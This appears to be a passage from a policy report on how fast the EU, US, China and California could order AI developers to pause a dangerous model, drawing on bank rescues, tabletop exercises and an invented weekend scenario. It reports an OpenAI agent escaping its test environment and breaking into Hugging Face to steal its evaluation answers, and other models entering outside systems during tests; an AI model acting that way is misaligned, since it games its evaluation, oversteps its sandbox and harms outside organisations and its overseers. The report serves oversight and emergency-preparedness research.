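| Demand information | It needs the information to check compliance | None, each request sets its own deadline |
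| Evaluate a model | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None, but the AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
| Require safeguards against a systemic risk | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None, but the evaluation comes first |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | None |
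| Issue an urgent interim order | There is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | None |
| Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules or refused a request | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

The Act calls most of these orders "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). To evaluate a model, the Commission may ask for its weights (the numbers that training produces) and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

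Suppose officials learn on a Friday that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, and that its developer seems to have skipped a required risk assessment. On paper, the Commission could order the model off the EU market that weekend, because its rules set no notice period for an interim order. Getting answers from the developer might take longer. Deadlines start on the next working day, so the deadline for a request sent on Friday evening would not start until Monday, whereas bank regulators did much of their work on weekends.

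The interim power to block a model, in force since 10 August 2026, may be open to challenge. The Commission created it in a regulation that is supposed to set procedures only for evaluations and fines. The Swiss court that ruled on Credit Suisse's bonds objected to similar overreach. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek the same result more slowly.

An order to leave the EU market is also a limited threat. An American developer with few European customers could defy one, much as HSBC was able to refuse British capital. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), points out that a company can also shut down the model in question and say it is now using a different one.

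### Models still inside the company

AI acceleration would probably begin inside a developer, with a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Keeping that model off the market would not stop the developer from using it to build the next one.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, but lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage an advanced model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market.

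What governments can order AI developers to do became a practical question in 2026, after several accidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was trying to steal the answers to its own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside organizations' systems during tests.

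A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower position than the one Soares received, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks even that is "a bit of a stretch". Both comments appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. On the official's reading, developers have duties during training, but regulators enforce them only after an escape. A sudden speedup in a company's research, without any accident, would not trigger enforcement.

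Regulators also have to know what is happening. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

Most incident-reporting rules depend on the developer to start the clock. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act, promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare these deadlines with those in two American states:

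- **California.** Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and other critical incidents within 15 days.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could give officials early warning that AI progress is accelerating, though three months is a long time if research is speeding up tenfold. The law does not let the state halt a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

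The law also may not cover some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training. If McCandlish is right that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, many of the law's duties may not apply to them. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues note that only Congress can generally override such state laws, despite a December 2025 executive order aimed at them.

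### What the US government can compel

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government assess new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

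The US government has some powers to compel AI developers, though they were written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can demand documents from companies it is investigating. Axios reported that the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 to learn about their safety incidents. The FTC can use these demands to find out what went wrong, but they do not stop a company from doing it again.

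The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law people most often suggest for an AI emergency. It lets the President make companies fill defense orders before other orders, and lets officials collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the information-collecting power to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could issue another without going to Congress while the power is in force, but most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it. The act is mainly meant to get companies to produce more, so it is an awkward basis for ordering a company to stop.

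The 1977 sanctions power is also a poor fit for an American developer, because it covers only threats that come mainly from abroad. Officials could use it against a foreign company, or perhaps to restrict foreign access to an American model, but they would struggle to describe an American company speeding up its own research in California as a foreign threat. Lawyers stretched a wartime law to close the banks in 1933, and a president might try something similar, but the developer would have good reason to sue.

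Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined this situation in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagining a company whose AI systems made its research ten times faster. They recommended emergency plans and clearer responsibilities for each agency, and noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI.

Export controls are the strongest federal power over training, because a developer cannot train a large model without chips. The Commerce Department can refuse an export license for chips without proving that any particular model is dangerous. But the controls mainly affect foreign developers, and they are slow to affect a company that already has its chips.

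### China's control over release

Unlike the EU and the United States, China requires some AI services to pass a review before release. Under Article 17 of its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must register the model and pass a security assessment. A regulator can therefore hold back a new service by not approving it, without proving that it has harmed anyone.

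Chinese officials check, among other things, whether a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The registration rule covers services for the public, so it does not clearly apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

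China has also done more than most countries to include AI in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that divide AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and describe what to do before, during and after an incident. The guidelines advise companies to monitor their models continuously and act quickly, but do not require it. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards agreed in advance for each level.

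China's written rules are a poor guide to how fast its government could act, because officials can pressure companies in ways that no regulation describes. Outsiders would also have trouble telling an order from a suggestion.

### How quickly governments have used these powers

The AI Office had a good reason to use its new powers as soon as they took effect. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic its own incidents on 30 July. Both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

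The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In mid-October, Euronews reported that officials had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more documents after finding the ones they volunteered insufficient. It reported no finding against either company.

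U.S. officials took 54 hours to protect SVB's depositors in 2023, but the comparison is partly unfair to the AI Office. The attacks were already over, and the office had no deadline like the opening of markets on Monday. It had also chosen to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its compulsory powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

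Staffing is a better reason to doubt that the EU could use its powers over a weekend. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that the AI Office had struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office could not compel access at the time, so the delay shows how long it can take to get developers' consent. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

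The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defense work.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still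 stood in mid-November.

The government could impose the designation without waiting for the courts and defend it later. But the power covers what the military buys. A developer can lose customers because of it, and the government might win concessions by threatening to use it, but it does not forbid the company to train a model. Anthropic kept releasing new models during the case.

A chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a firmer legal basis. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centers. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect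 before officials have addressed public comments.

The rule could slow training itself. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that forecast is right, the rule would slow a frontier developer more than any other action described here, but the effect would take months and would fall on a company outside the United States.

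With American developers, the government has relied more on requests. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to Digg's summary of the report. The companies had told the government that their AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography.

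OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, although that was reportedly the main thing the NSA wanted. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They took these precautions within days, without a court case or a formal order. LTCM's partners had also brought their problem to officials, but they needed money, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could keep working if they refused.

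## What an AI regulator would need to act within days

California's governor and members of Congress have proposed emergency powers that would let a government order AI developers to stop. The NSA reportedly only asked them to. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and their published outlines don't settle much of what determined how fast governments rescued banks, such as who decides and on what evidence.

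### Proposals for emergency powers

California's plan comes closest to dealing with AI acceleration. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Johnson reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The recommendations would also let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for independent testing during training, not only before release.

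Newsom vetoed a similar "kill switch" in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on legislation in January 2027 (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). By then, more than two years will have passed since the veto, and legislators will not yet have voted on anything.

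Three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, objects that the summaries of this bill and of California's plan do not specify what evidence would be enough to act.

A draft bill circulated by Anthropic would let a judge in Washington block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This high threshold protects companies, including Anthropic, from arbitrary orders, but a company whose research had sped up tenfold without hurting anyone would probably not meet it.

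Britain has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. The government cannot halt the release of a model, has no legal right to examine one, and has too little control over training and over models that companies use internally. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only when developers cooperate.

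Chatham House recommends powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. These would let officials demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, within limits enforced by courts. It also wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 deal to phase down HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, which countries reached relatively quickly because a US-led draft had been ready for years.

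Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should set off an emergency response. Their study for the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommends shared criteria for detecting such incidents, legal protection for employees who report them, and regular drills by developers. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

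Wasil and colleagues consider a scenario in which research becomes ten times faster and an AI company's managers refuse a request from safety staff for a pause. They recommend that, within 48 hours of detecting this, the government halt development of the system, secure its weights against theft, and bring together AI and national security experts. US officials would need a new power to halt development. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a graded series of responses to a loss of control, from monitoring to emergency shutdowns and controls on computing power.

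### What officials did in exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulated AI crises, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Two *Infinite Potential* reports each describe an exercise, one about a cyberattack by AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and the other about a race with China (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

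All three used the same basic design. Players took the roles of senior officials, discussed a crisis, and then received news that changed it.

| Exercise | Size | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 4 runs, 50 players in all | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles | A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading |
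| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months | A US company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support |
| European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 runs, 15–20 players each | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks | A competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download |

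In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines and networks, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They also needed to know who was responsible, because they wanted to prepare for war if China had attacked but wanted China's help if AI agents had acted alone, and they could not do both.

Two Moonshots is the closest of the three to an AI acceleration. Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true and how much time they had. Those who worried more about safety than about losing to China preferred to seek an agreement with it, but many players wanted to help AI companies move faster, with investment and looser energy rules. A government that learns of an acceleration may therefore decide to support it.

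In Europe, players spent time arguing whether the attacks were a national crisis instead of responding to them. They relied on the developer's own assessment of its model. The government in the scenario had also funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

These exercises can show what information and tools people in such roles would ask for. Players in Robot Insurgency and in Europe wanted governments to get better at assessing AI models, so the request is less likely to reflect the quirks of one group. Players in Europe wanted governments to be able to judge a model independently of its developer, while many in Robot Insurgency thought the work might require partnerships with AI companies. The evidence is limited because RAND wrote the scenarios and chose which points to report, and only 17 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were current or former government officials.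 Most of the others were analysts.

The exercises cannot measure how fast a real government would act. Each Robot Insurgency session lasted two hours, and a facilitator told players what had happened. None of the three scenarios involved a company that sped up its own research and refused to stop. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun their exercise with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would better test whether that ability changes decisions.

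Other exercises have been broader. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions of an exercise about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which urges governments to act immediately, is based on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with the office that serves Canada's cabinet. An exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. The 2004 British exercise exposed gaps that the Treasury had still not closed when Northern Rock failed.

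### Eight requirements

The proposals, the exercises and the bank rescues together suggest what a regulator would need:

| Requirement | What it means for AI | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal data | Developers send the regulator figures on research speed and computing power | Players in Europe had only the developer's account |
| Resident technical staff | Inspectors work inside each company, as they do at nuclear plants | Wasil and colleagues want them to have access to security-relevant information |
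| Graded orders | Report more often, then limit access to a model, then pause a training run | Officials can start before they are certain |
| Orders drafted in advance | Lawyers prepare the text of each order | The FDIC's templates helped it open bridge banks quickly |
| Named decision-makers | A few officials, with deputies, can sign at any hour | About ten people approved the March 2023 rescue |
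| Rules on compensation | The law sets out who pays if the alarm was false | Credit Suisse's bondholders sued over a loss they had not accepted |
| Automatic expiry | Each order lapses after a set number of days | Ireland could not withdraw its two-year guarantee |
| Court review | A judge examines the order soon after it takes effect | Chatham House wants courts to limit emergency powers |

Resident staff alone would not be enough, because examiners at SVB knew about its problems and still waited. Each order would also need a trigger, and developers have already written some. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting development among those elements. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework in China with "yellow lines", which call for more safeguards, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on development or release. A regulator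 could order reporting when a developer crosses a yellow line and a pause when it crosses a red one.

Compensation could be affordable if the law covered only idle equipment. If a paused training run used 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a two-week pause would cost about $100 million. The company's lost sales and its lost lead over competitors could be worth far more, so legislators would have to decide whether to cover those too.

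Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before an order takes effect, while US regulators can close a failing bank first and defend the decision in court later. A compromise would let a temporary order take effect at once and lapse unless a judge approved it within a few days.

### A hypothetical case, from Thursday to Monday

The following case and its timings are invented. A Californian developer that also sells its models in Europe measures the speed of its research. On Thursday, it finds that an unreleased model has been making its research ten times faster for two weeks. The model has not escaped or hurt anyone, and the developer wants to continue.

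| Time | Under the law of December 2026 | With the eight requirements | Where time is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | Only the company knows | The regulator gets the same figure, which exceeds a trigger | Present law: no clear duty to report |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | An employee calls a federal official, who looks for the right agency | A duty officer orders the company to keep its records and report every six hours | Present law: nobody is in charge |
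| Saturday, noon | Officials ask for a pause, and the company offers a briefing | Resident staff confirm much of the speedup, and the regulator limits use of the model | Present law: consent. New powers: checking the evidence |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Government lawyers search for a power to use | Three named officials hear the company and order a 14-day pause | Present law: doubtful authority. New powers: the hearing |
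| Monday, 9 a.m. | Research continues | Training has stopped, and a judge receives the order | Present law: no order to enforce |

It is generous to assume that the employee would call. Without that call, California might first learn of the speedup from the company's summary of risks from internal use, normally due every three months. At ten times the old pace, the company would do about two and a half years of research in that time. If the European Commission sent a request for information on Saturday, the company's deadline would not start running until Monday.

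The new powers remove most delays other than the time needed to check the evidence. Resident staff would have to find out whether the company had changed how it counted experiments, and whether more experiments were producing better models. In this case they would have less than two days. If they needed two weeks, the regulator could still demand reports and limit use of the model, but it would have weak grounds for stopping the training run.

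Officials would also need a plan for the end of the pause. The FDIC can sell a failed bank or wind it up, but there is no similar procedure for a model that may be dangerous. Wasil and colleagues speculate that the United States would nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with other countries, which could take years. A 14-day order would give officials time to test the model, but they would have to decide beforehand which test results they would accept before letting the company restart.

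### Why a regulator might match a central bank

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than bank regulators do. Wasil and colleagues suggest monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, whereas US regulators oversee thousands of banks and credit unions. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, usually in big data centers, so inspectors would know where to go. Stopping a training run also does less lasting damage than closing a bank, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, while a bank that has lost its depositors may never get them back.

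Developers have also promised in their own policies to halt under certain conditions. An order to keep such a promise would be easier to defend in court than a new demand.

Concentrated computing power helps only if officials can see how companies use it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them. Even an inspector inside a data center might not be able to tell whether chips are answering customers' questions or doing AI research. An order to pause one large training run is therefore easier to check than an order to stop using AI for research. Checking the second order would require staff with access to the company's systems.

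### Why it might not

Critics could object that an AI regulator would have less clear evidence than the Fed had. The Fed could see that Signature's account was overdrawn, but a developer could plausibly argue that its own research figures exaggerate real progress. The graded orders partly answer this, because officials need less proof to ask for data than to stop a company's work. Officials may also have more time than the Thursday case allows, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually. But when trouble builds gradually, officials can easily keep waiting, as supervisors did at SVB.

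False alarms would be common even with a good test. Suppose a regulator makes 1,000 checks, and a dangerous acceleration is under way in 20 of them. The test catches 90 percent of the real cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. It would produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16 percent of alarms would be real. If resident staff then made a second, independent check that was equally accurate, about 62 percent of the cases flagged by both checks would be real. The second check would help less if it relied on the same company figures. Pausing training after the first alarm would usually be a mistake, but asking for more data would do little harm.

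A financially healthy developer could also resist, because it would not need the government's money as SVB's depositors did. Clear legal powers and compensation would weaken its case in court, but it would still have reasons to fight. The government might hesitate too, as players did in Europe when they had to act against a company the state had funded.

Foreign competition makes a pause harder to defend, though a short pause by one country loses little ground if its company is the only one that has sped up. If an American company working at ten times the normal pace stops for 14 days, a foreign competitor working at the normal pace gains 14 days of ordinary progress, which the American company can make up in less than two days. If the competitor has also sped up tenfold, it gains 140 days of ordinary progress. Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to China, set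 up before any crisis, to deal with a rogue AI agent.

Smaller countries have a different problem, because developers could stop selling there. Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). His argument is a good one against a British order to stop training in California, but it is weaker against a US regulator, which would have jurisdiction over the companies and many of their data centers.

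The remaining objection is that a government could use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a federal court found that one of the government's measures was unconstitutional retaliation. Broadly worded powers add to the risk. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would give it wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith criticizes the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

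Narrow triggers, a requirement for several signatures, expiry dates and court review would all make abuse harder, but some would also slow the regulator down. They also need careful drafting, because if officials could renew a 14-day order on the same evidence, they could keep a company closed for as long as they liked.
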